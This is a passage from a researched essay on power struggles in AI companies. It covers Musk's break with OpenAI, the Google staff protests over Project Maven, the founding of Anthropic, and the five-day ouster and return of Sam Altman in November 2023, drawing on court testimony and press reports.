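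Musk had apparently told the two men that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that this would stop being true once the company was on track to build AGI, because the company would then matter much more than any individual in it. In 2017 OpenAI had few assets apart from its researchers, so the two could do a lot of damage by resigning. A company with finished models and billions of dollars of hardware might survive without them, so they had to raise any objection to Musk's control before they agreed to the deal.

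The email's senders admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had kept them from arguing about control earlier. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing.

Musk answered nine minutes later, according to the email timestamps. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund it until they had made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were now off the table. It was still an ultimatum, but he now wanted a promise to stay instead of a controlling stake. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

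In early October Zilis explained what Musk meant by commitment. Brockman and Sutskever would give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for a certain time, and sign a non-solicitation agreement promising not to recruit colleagues to another venture. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), they considered the terms but never accepted them. Musk had told them that their greatest power was the power to leave. The terms would have taken that away, while he would have remained free to build a competitor at Tesla.

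Musk's alternative was to merge OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the team did not want to work there. In his notes from 6 November, Brockman ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do their own thing third. He also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. If he was right, Musk's halt to funding was a serious problem for the following years but did not force the team to give in that winter. Replacing him as a funder still looked hard. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had supplied 70% of the cash contributions and predicted that other donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the $10 billion figure.

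Musk made his last attempt on 31 January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google. Unless they fixed things, he said, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course but wanted to expand it, and reported a "very large appetite" among investors. Musk left the following month. In December 2018, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change and told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

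Musk's threat was credible, and he carried it out, but he got neither control nor the merger. The people he was pressing cared more about who would control AGI than about his money, and they had enough time to find other funding. Most of it came from Microsoft, whose 2019 investment gave it approval rights over some of OpenAI's later decisions. Musk used up his leverage by stopping his donations and then leaving, and he tried to influence OpenAI again in 2024 through a lawsuit.

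### How each side reads the break

Musk says his co-founders deceived him. He testified that he knew about early talks on a for-profit but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). He repeatedly said that growth would have diluted his majority of board seats. One of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, argued that the real issue was Brockman's desire for wealth. NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him* reported that Brockman acknowledged in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion.

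Altman testified that Musk wanted lasting control and left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. According to Quartz, Altman said the co-founders asked Musk what would happen if he died while in control, and Musk replied that he had not thought about it much and that perhaps his children should inherit it. OpenAI points out that Musk had a public benefit corporation registered on 15 September 2017 as the proposed new OpenAI.

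That registration and Musk's own emails make it hard to believe that he objected in principle to a for-profit that September. But he also claims that the others misled him later, and the evidence supports him better on that. On 6 November Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a nasty fight over any conversion, and thought Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, just without him. In the same notes he wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie".

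OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because accepting them would have been deceptive. The two also considered voting him off the board but decided that it would be wrong. The notes support OpenAI's explanation, since Brockman was plainly worried about what he could honestly promise. But the notes also show that he was hiding something from Musk while still hoping for his donations. The trial did not settle which account was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

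### Google staff and Project Maven

Two months after Musk's last ultimatum to OpenAI, Google's staff began a campaign in which each person had much less at stake. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*), and the total later rose to about 4,000. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned.

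The 3,000 signatories were only about 3.5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. But the specialists Google needed for its AI work were far fewer and could easily find other jobs. The Maven contract was also small by Google's standards, reportedly worth $9 million initially, though managers hoped it would lead to larger ones. A few more resignations among top researchers could have cost Google more than Maven would have earned that year.

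In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published a set of AI Principles. It promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology. The ban they got was narrower, and Google had written it and could change it. In October Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the protest was probably only part of the reason.

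In August 2018 Google employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of them anonymously called organising against each project in turn "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November some 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, who had been required to settle disputes outside court. Protests at several technology companies over contracts with US immigration agencies had less clear results.

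In February 2025, less than seven years after making its weapons pledge, Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, co-signed the announcement with his colleague James Manyika. They cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

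Google had made the pledge by a single decision and could undo it the same way. The signatories of 2018 could hold the company to it only through its reputation and their own willingness to protest again. By 2025 many other companies had accepted military work, so Google had less to lose by breaking the pledge. The protest kept Google out of Maven but did not stop the programme, because the Pentagon found other contractors.

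### Why staff had so much influence, and whether it lasted

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the best-known explanation of these successes. He surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and interviewed some of the activists and diplomats involved. He opens his paper with Hassabis's 2019 remark that researchers should "vote with their feet", because there were not enough of them to go around. Hassabis was negotiating with Google for DeepMind's autonomy in those years.

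Belfield attributes the staff's bargaining power to five factors from research on unions. Technology products need constant maintenance, so a company cannot stockpile output and wait out a strike. Google sells largely to the public, which makes it more sensitive to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, whose main customers are large organisations. AI laboratories depend on skilled people who are hard to replace. Demand for these people also seemed to exceed supply, since in 2018 specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Finally, many of them were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

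The structure of bargaining was the only factor that favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Belfield also compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists who influenced arms control in the 1970s. Such groups are most persuasive when an issue is new and technical and their members agree with one another, as many AI researchers did about weapons. In April 2018, for example, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a joint centre with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

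Belfield started from known campaigns, many of them successful, so his paper cannot show how often staff with the same advantages lost. He also left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand. He expected universities and online courses to train many more, which would weaken each researcher's position unless demand grew too. Demand grew faster, at least for top researchers. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People who can get such offers have more leverage than anyone who signed the Maven letter, but most staff at a large company cannot get them.

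He also asked whether the community would stay united. He warned that as it grew, newcomers might not share its norms, and that those who wanted closer ties with the military might become the more cohesive side. This is largely what happened. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Google had responded to a protest in 2018 with a set of principles, but in April 2024 it dismissed staff after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The campaigners counted about 50 dismissals.

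He was partly right that staff organising might become more permanent. Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, but it represented a small minority and had no right to bargain for the rest. His view that reliance on skilled labour would continue to favour staff has held up better, though this reliance now seems to help them most when the skilled people agree. He points out in his paper's appendix that employees were an unexpected third party whose consent the government and company managers needed for military AI. Employees could withhold that consent only while most of the people able to do the work refused.

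### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

A group of senior researchers at OpenAI had the scarce skills that Belfield described and agreed on what was wrong, and they chose to leave. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research who had led the work on the language model GPT-3, left at the end of 2020. Over the next few months he, his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues founded Anthropic.

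*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces the split to a disagreement over how seriously to take the chance that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously. By Hao's account, he thought Altman had not been open about the terms of the Microsoft deal, and had told people what they wanted to hear to win their agreement, so they learned the truth too late. He considered this immoral and thought it could endanger humanity. OpenAI's safety researchers also felt the company was using their work for commercial ends. Several of its most valuable techniques, including training models on human feedback, had begun as safety projects.

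Amodei gave a different account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling products, and noted that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own. In a friendly announcement in December 2020, OpenAI said it expected the new project to focus less on products and more on research, and wished the group well. Neither account mentions the distrust of Altman that Hao describes. Departing executives and their former employers both have reasons to keep such distrust quiet. Hao, however, was writing after Anthropic's founders had become OpenAI's competitors, when both camps had reason to remember the quarrel as a matter of principle.

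In every account, Anthropic's founders had tried to change OpenAI from inside and concluded that they could not. They did not publish an open letter or organise a mass pledge to resign. They had no vote on OpenAI's board, and Altman had Microsoft's money and computing power behind him. They were, however, unusually well placed to leave and start their own company. A team that had just built GPT-3 could expect to raise money, and funding for AI safety was growing quickly. *Gods and Demons* cites estimates that it exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round in May 2021. It could also buy computing power from a cloud provider, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to give up Google's computers to gain their independence.

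The departures won no known concession from OpenAI. They removed several of Altman's most senior critics from the company, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would predict, although new recruits from the AI safety movement soon joined both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders could now choose their own company's structure and research, but they also added another competitor to a race that many people in their movement considered dangerous. *Gods and Demons* argues that the safety camp and its opponents had more in common than they admitted, since both treated AGI as nearly inevitable and wanted their own side to control it.

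Researchers who stayed at OpenAI had less to lose in a future dispute once Anthropic existed, because they had another possible employer that could use their skills, shared many of their concerns and already employed people they knew.

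## Five days at OpenAI, November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees and six directors. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman worked at the company, and Brockman, its president, also chaired the board. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Three more directors, including Musk's former go-between Shivon Zilis, had left earlier that year and had not been replaced.

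OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors, four on a board of six, remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. After the board departures, directors friendly with Altman no longer held a majority.

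At the outside directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the outside directors. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (Marketing AI Institute, *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*). He also acknowledged that he had not checked several of Murati's accounts with the people they concerned.

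### The dismissal

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026) described the document, using evidence from the trial, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The directors told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

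The board members who removed Altman had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that they had also not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files. Secrecy stopped Altman from organising resistance before the vote, but it also meant that the people whose cooperation the board needed learned of the decision at almost the same time as the public.

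On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. Scott told colleagues in an email that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". GeekWire found the message among more than 200 court documents, many of them exhibits Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

The board dismissed Altman by video call at noon Pacific time, and OpenAI immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board also removed Brockman as a director but intended to keep him as president. At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

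Brockman resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and a few other researchers also resigned that night. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. These were mostly private promises, and the board could still hope that few people would keep them.

Nadella asked the directors for a fuller explanation but did not get one. At the trial he called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have called Microsoft before the board acted, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's approval rights covered changes to OpenAI's structure but not the dismissal of its chief executive, so Nadella had no formal way to stop it.

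### Saturday's deadline

OpenAI's senior executives soon turned against the board as well. Bloomberg reported that Murati, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap pressed for new directors. Sutskever testified that at a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

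The executives' threat was unlikely to sway a director who held that view, because she was prepared to accept the loss they warned of. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he testified that he did not think she was that weekend. Toner has since stated her position more mildly, saying that the company's destruction might be compatible with its purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

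Altman and the board were talking again by Saturday morning. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 a.m., Altman said he was on a call with the directors. Nadella replied that he had "one idea" and asked Altman to call him when he was done.

Later that day The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman and Brockman return. Many employees were reportedly ready to quit if this did not happen by 5 p.m. The directors let the deadline pass, no mass resignation followed that evening, and the talks continued on Sunday. Staff could easily wait another day before quitting, so the deadline put less pressure on the board than the threat of resignations did.

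The sources do not establish whether all the directors had agreed to resign or only some had discussed it. A text Altman sent Murati on Sunday, asking why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", gives the report some support. The terms of any return were also in dispute. Altman had told investors he would want a new board and a new governance structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) cited.

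At 8:25 p.m. on Saturday, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary and would file the papers when Washington state's offices opened on Monday. It would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", Smith wrote. Altman replied "kk". He now had an alternative that did not depend on OpenAI's directors, less than a day and a half after losing his job.

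### The board's search for alternatives

The directors also needed an alternative, and one possibility was a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI about three years earlier. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, probably on Saturday and no later than Sunday. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. A call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, followed.

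According to Sutskever, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He did not know what the obstacles were. He was very unhappy with the proposal but described the other directors as "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive.

After the deposition became public, Toner wrote that she had not set up the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support for a merger. Their accounts conflict directly on the directors' support but less on the call, because Sutskever had testified that he did not know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her. In her own testimony, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

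Sutskever may have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to consider the idea for support. Both accounts describe a brief conversation from years before, but they agree that the board explored the idea. Anthropic could have supplied a chief executive and researchers who already knew how to build large language models, although it could not have replaced most of OpenAI's staff at once.

The board also approached individual candidates. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, reportedly declined.

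### Sunday's talks and the appointment of Emmett Shear

Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. According to press reports, Altman's side wanted the board to reinstate him and clear him of wrongdoing. D'Angelo was looking for a compromise. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Nadella had said it "doesn't work" and had told D'Angelo they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

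The board had chosen Murati as interim chief executive, but by now she was trying to bring Altman back. She told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. An interim chief executive could try to use her hiring power this way, but the board could stop her by replacing her. Toner testified that Murati would not stay in the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to fire Altman. Toner thought Murati herself had a pivotal role in legitimizing it, since her complaints had contributed to the decision.

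The board decided to replace Murati. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, he asked whether things were going well or badly, and mentioned that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors would not let Altman join their meeting. He offered to "just walk away if that helps", and wondered whether they were preparing lawsuits against him. Murati told him the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would be a "rando twitch guy".

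Field places this exchange at about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, but that cannot be San Francisco time, because the board appointed the new chief executive on Sunday night and The Information (2023) published news of Microsoft's response at 12:17 a.m. If the exhibit uses Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco, Murati sent the warning at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as chief executive after she had held the job for two days. In a statement that Murati refused to sign, the board called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company.

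Shear's appointment gave the board a chief executive who owed nothing to Altman, and he promised to have the dismissal investigated. But the appointment also ended hopes of bringing Altman back through talks that night. Dozens of employees reportedly announced they were leaving.

### Microsoft's offer

Shortly after midnight, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft in a new AI research group. Microsoft planned to house the group in Microsoft RAI Inc., a subsidiary it had prepared on Saturday. It said it would hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

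A job offer alone would not have made up for the equity that employees stood to lose. Many held unvested equity, and some expected to sell vested equity in a planned tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the team at about $25 billion. That would have been enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. The estimate averages roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though individual holdings varied widely, and is almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI.

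The figure seems to have become public only through the lawsuit, so most people who signed the staff letter on Monday probably did not know how much Microsoft was prepared to spend. They did know Nadella had made a public promise and that Microsoft could afford to keep it. Other employers were also recruiting them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who then ran the start-up Inflection, invited them to "come run with us".

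Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing". Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company (Carrier Management, 2023), and that stake would have fallen sharply in value if OpenAI had lost its staff. But Nadella thought it would be worse if they went to competitors. He had heard talk of Altman and his colleagues starting a new company, and he also worried that they would go to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury.

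The offer protected Microsoft whichever way the dispute ended. On Monday, Nadella said he would support Altman at either Microsoft or OpenAI. He also reassured customers that Microsoft had the technology and computing power to continue its AI services if OpenAI collapsed. The directors could reject his advice but could not stop him from hiring people who resigned. Their best response would have been to persuade enough employees to stay.

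### The staff letter

Employees had a letter to the board ready by Monday morning. It accused the directors of being "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened that the signatories would join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless the board met these demands:

- All current directors had to resign.
- Before leaving, they had to appoint two new lead independent directors. The letter suggested Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.
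- The board also had to reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The letter's demands appear in The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here*. The signatories set no deadline. This spared them another one that might pass without consequences, but it also let the directors wait to see who would leave. The signatories did not specify whether Altman and Brockman should regain their board seats as well as their jobs, which left room for a compromise.

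The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. They also wrote that replacing Murati was "against the best interests of the company". Murati was the first to sign. In their texts, Altman had asked her whether it was time to send the employees' letter, and she had answered that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". She was trying to get the directors' decision reversed when she described their views this way. The texts do not show who wrote the letter.

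Sutskever also signed, which meant he was demanding his own resignation from the board. He apologised publicly, writing "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" and promising to do all he could to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He told lawyers in 2025 that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

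Early that morning, Murati texted Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. "For real this time?" he asked. She answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. But his signature did not change who had formal control. After Altman and Brockman's removal, the board had four directors, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever three to one.

Reported signature counts differ mainly because people were still signing. The letter had 505 names when it became public on Monday morning. The New Republic described this as more than 70% of the staff, but it was about 66% of the 770 employees. The higher percentage probably came from an early post by the journalist Kara Swisher, quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), that put the staff at 700. By Monday afternoon, more than 700 people had signed.

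Later reports gave different totals. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 signatories, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported 737. The commonly quoted figures of 738 and 745 are consistent with the same rising count. People with direct knowledge put the total at 747 by the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That was 97% of the workforce, or all but 23 employees. Field puts the final count at more than 750.

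These figures come from copies of the letter and from people close to the campaign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. A few doubtful names would make little difference to a total that high. People disagree more about how many signatories would have resigned.

The remaining directors did not give way on Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that they were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. By then, some OpenAI customers were asking its competitors Anthropic and Cohere about switching. Murati, who was worried about losing researchers, asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team so that they would not go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Hassabis at Google and Musk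 at xAI.

### Legal threats

On Monday, Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) reported that some investors were also studying their options with legal advisers because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. One person at a venture fund told the Financial Times that legal action could come "as soon as tomorrow" but did not explain what form it would take. The sources in both reports spoke anonymously. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit.

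Investors would have had difficulty winning a suit. The directors owed them no duty to increase profits, so a large loss would not by itself have shown that the directors had broken the law. But even a weak case could have exposed the directors to legal costs and years of questioning, which made the threat useful to the investors. There is no public sign that any investor filed a suit before the dispute ended.

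Toner told the Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, had said the board's decision might bring the company down. She said the lawyer also told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations directors owe to their organisation, if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic, Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

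The lawyer's argument depended on the directors having a duty to keep OpenAI's business alive. Toner thought their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which could in principle survive the company. A court might have had to decide whether the directors had exercised reasonable care, as well as whether they had pursued the right purpose. Toner did not resign on the spot after the warning, and she was still a director when the talks resumed on Tuesday. Hers is the only public account of this conversation.

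### Microsoft's say over the new directors

Late on Monday, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, told staff that "intense discussions" were continuing and that the parties would speak again in the morning. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman messaged Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and the parties were considering a five-member board. The plan included the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, but other seats were still open.

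Altman then asked the Microsoft executives about particular candidates. They objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott wrote "Strong strong no". Scott suggested the former video-game executive Bing Gordon, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out his ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, according to GeekWire, which obtained a version of the messages with most names restored.

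The executives also proposed people they liked. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith recommended Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, as "solid, thoughtful, calm". Scott listed half a dozen others. He also joked that he could leave Microsoft for six months and do it himself, and Nadella gave that suggestion a thumbs down.

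Later on Tuesday, Altman proposed a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith called the plan too risky, objecting that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom Smith considered intelligent but "mercurial". Altman was willing to accept the plan, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether they could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

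Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof that Microsoft influenced the nonprofit's board without having a formal role in it. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When asked why he had proposed nobody with a background in AI safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

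Nadella was right about formal control, since only the remaining directors could appoint new ones. But Altman was asking for more than advice when he checked whether Microsoft would accept the plan. He would need the company's support after his return, and it had offered him a job if the talks failed, so he had good reason not to propose anyone its executives opposed.

The outcome suggests Microsoft's influence had limits. Nobody from its list joined the board that week, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Taylor's name had already appeared in the staff letter and reportedly on a list investors had prepared. Greene did not get a seat, but it is impossible to tell from the messages whether the directors would have chosen her otherwise. Desmond-Hellmann, Nadella's suggestion, became a director the following March.

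### The settlement

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts date it to 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, replacing Shear, who had held the post for about two days. Brockman also returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat. Taylor became chairman, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other directors.

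| Demand in the staff letter | Result |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined |
| Altman reinstated | Returned as chief executive without a board seat |
| Brockman reinstated | Returned to the company without a board seat |

The staff got most of what they had asked for. The old board kept one member, D'Angelo, on the new board, where he was someone who had heard the original complaints and voted for the dismissal. This was a concession by Altman, who had repeatedly insisted that everyone who supported his removal should resign. Altman also agreed to an investigation, and for the time being he would answer to a board on which he had no vote. There is still dispute about why the old directors accepted these terms after holding out on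 Monday.

Altman and Brockman never took up their jobs at Microsoft, and Microsoft did not have to spend the $25 billion. The tender offer went ahead. Sutskever lost his board seat but stayed at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left to start another AI company.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month, less than four months after losing his seat, along with three new directors. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the firm had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman said that the new directors had received oral briefings on the findings, but someone involved in the investigation disputed this.

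## Why the OpenAI board lost

On the Monday after they dismissed Altman, the directors held out even though almost every employee had signed a letter threatening to leave. A day later they agreed to reinstate him, and most of them gave up their seats. Proposed explanations for the board's defeat include Microsoft's offer of jobs to the staff, the money employees stood to lose, the board's refusal to explain itself, loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues, and desertion by the board's own allies. Several of these can be true at once, because employees may have signed the letter for different reasons.

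Most of the evidence about motives comes from depositions and testimony that witnesses gave in *Musk v. Altman*, about two years or more after the events. Nearly all of them had a stake. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, Murati had founded a competing company, and Toner and McCauley had a decision to defend. Sutskever also ran a competitor, but he still held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

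### Jobs at Microsoft

Dozens of people had reportedly announced on Sunday night that they were leaving. Early on Monday, Microsoft promised to hire any OpenAI employee, and by the end of the day 747 people had signed a letter threatening to leave. The promise probably made most people more willing to sign, since they no longer had to fear unemployment. But the board had appointed Shear only hours earlier, and anger about that might have led many of them to sign anyway. The two events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

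Microsoft offered OpenAI's researchers a place where the whole team could carry on under the same leaders, with enough computing power for their work. The researchers could have found jobs without Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the market for skilled AI developers was booming. But a researcher who went to Google alone would have left her project and colleagues behind.

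Microsoft's offer made employees' threat to quit more credible, but it does not explain why they wanted Altman back. Many had reportedly made that threat on Saturday, more than a day before Microsoft's announcement, and hundreds joined an online campaign, posting hearts in support of his return, as Field describes.

### The tender offer

Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they had had few earlier chances to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts the valuation at $80 billion when the sale closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion the year before. It also reports that after Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees who were weeks away from selling had a strong reason to want the sale rescued, and Altman's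 return looked like the surest way to do that.

The chapter calls such employees "superstakeholders", meaning people a company cannot do without who also own a share of its future profits. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote or sue, whereas superstakeholders can stop the company from working. On this view, OpenAI shielded its board from shareholders and then gave equity to people who could do the board more harm. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an essay from a Columbia Law School blog, similarly argues that the letter would have meant more if the signatories had not been hoping to profit.

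Sutskever does not fit this explanation well. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, infers that Sutskever was probably the largest individual shareholder. He held about a seventh of the total, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing his equity. His case shows that a large holding did not determine a person's opinion of Altman, but it is weak evidence about an engineer who was counting on the sale to buy a house.

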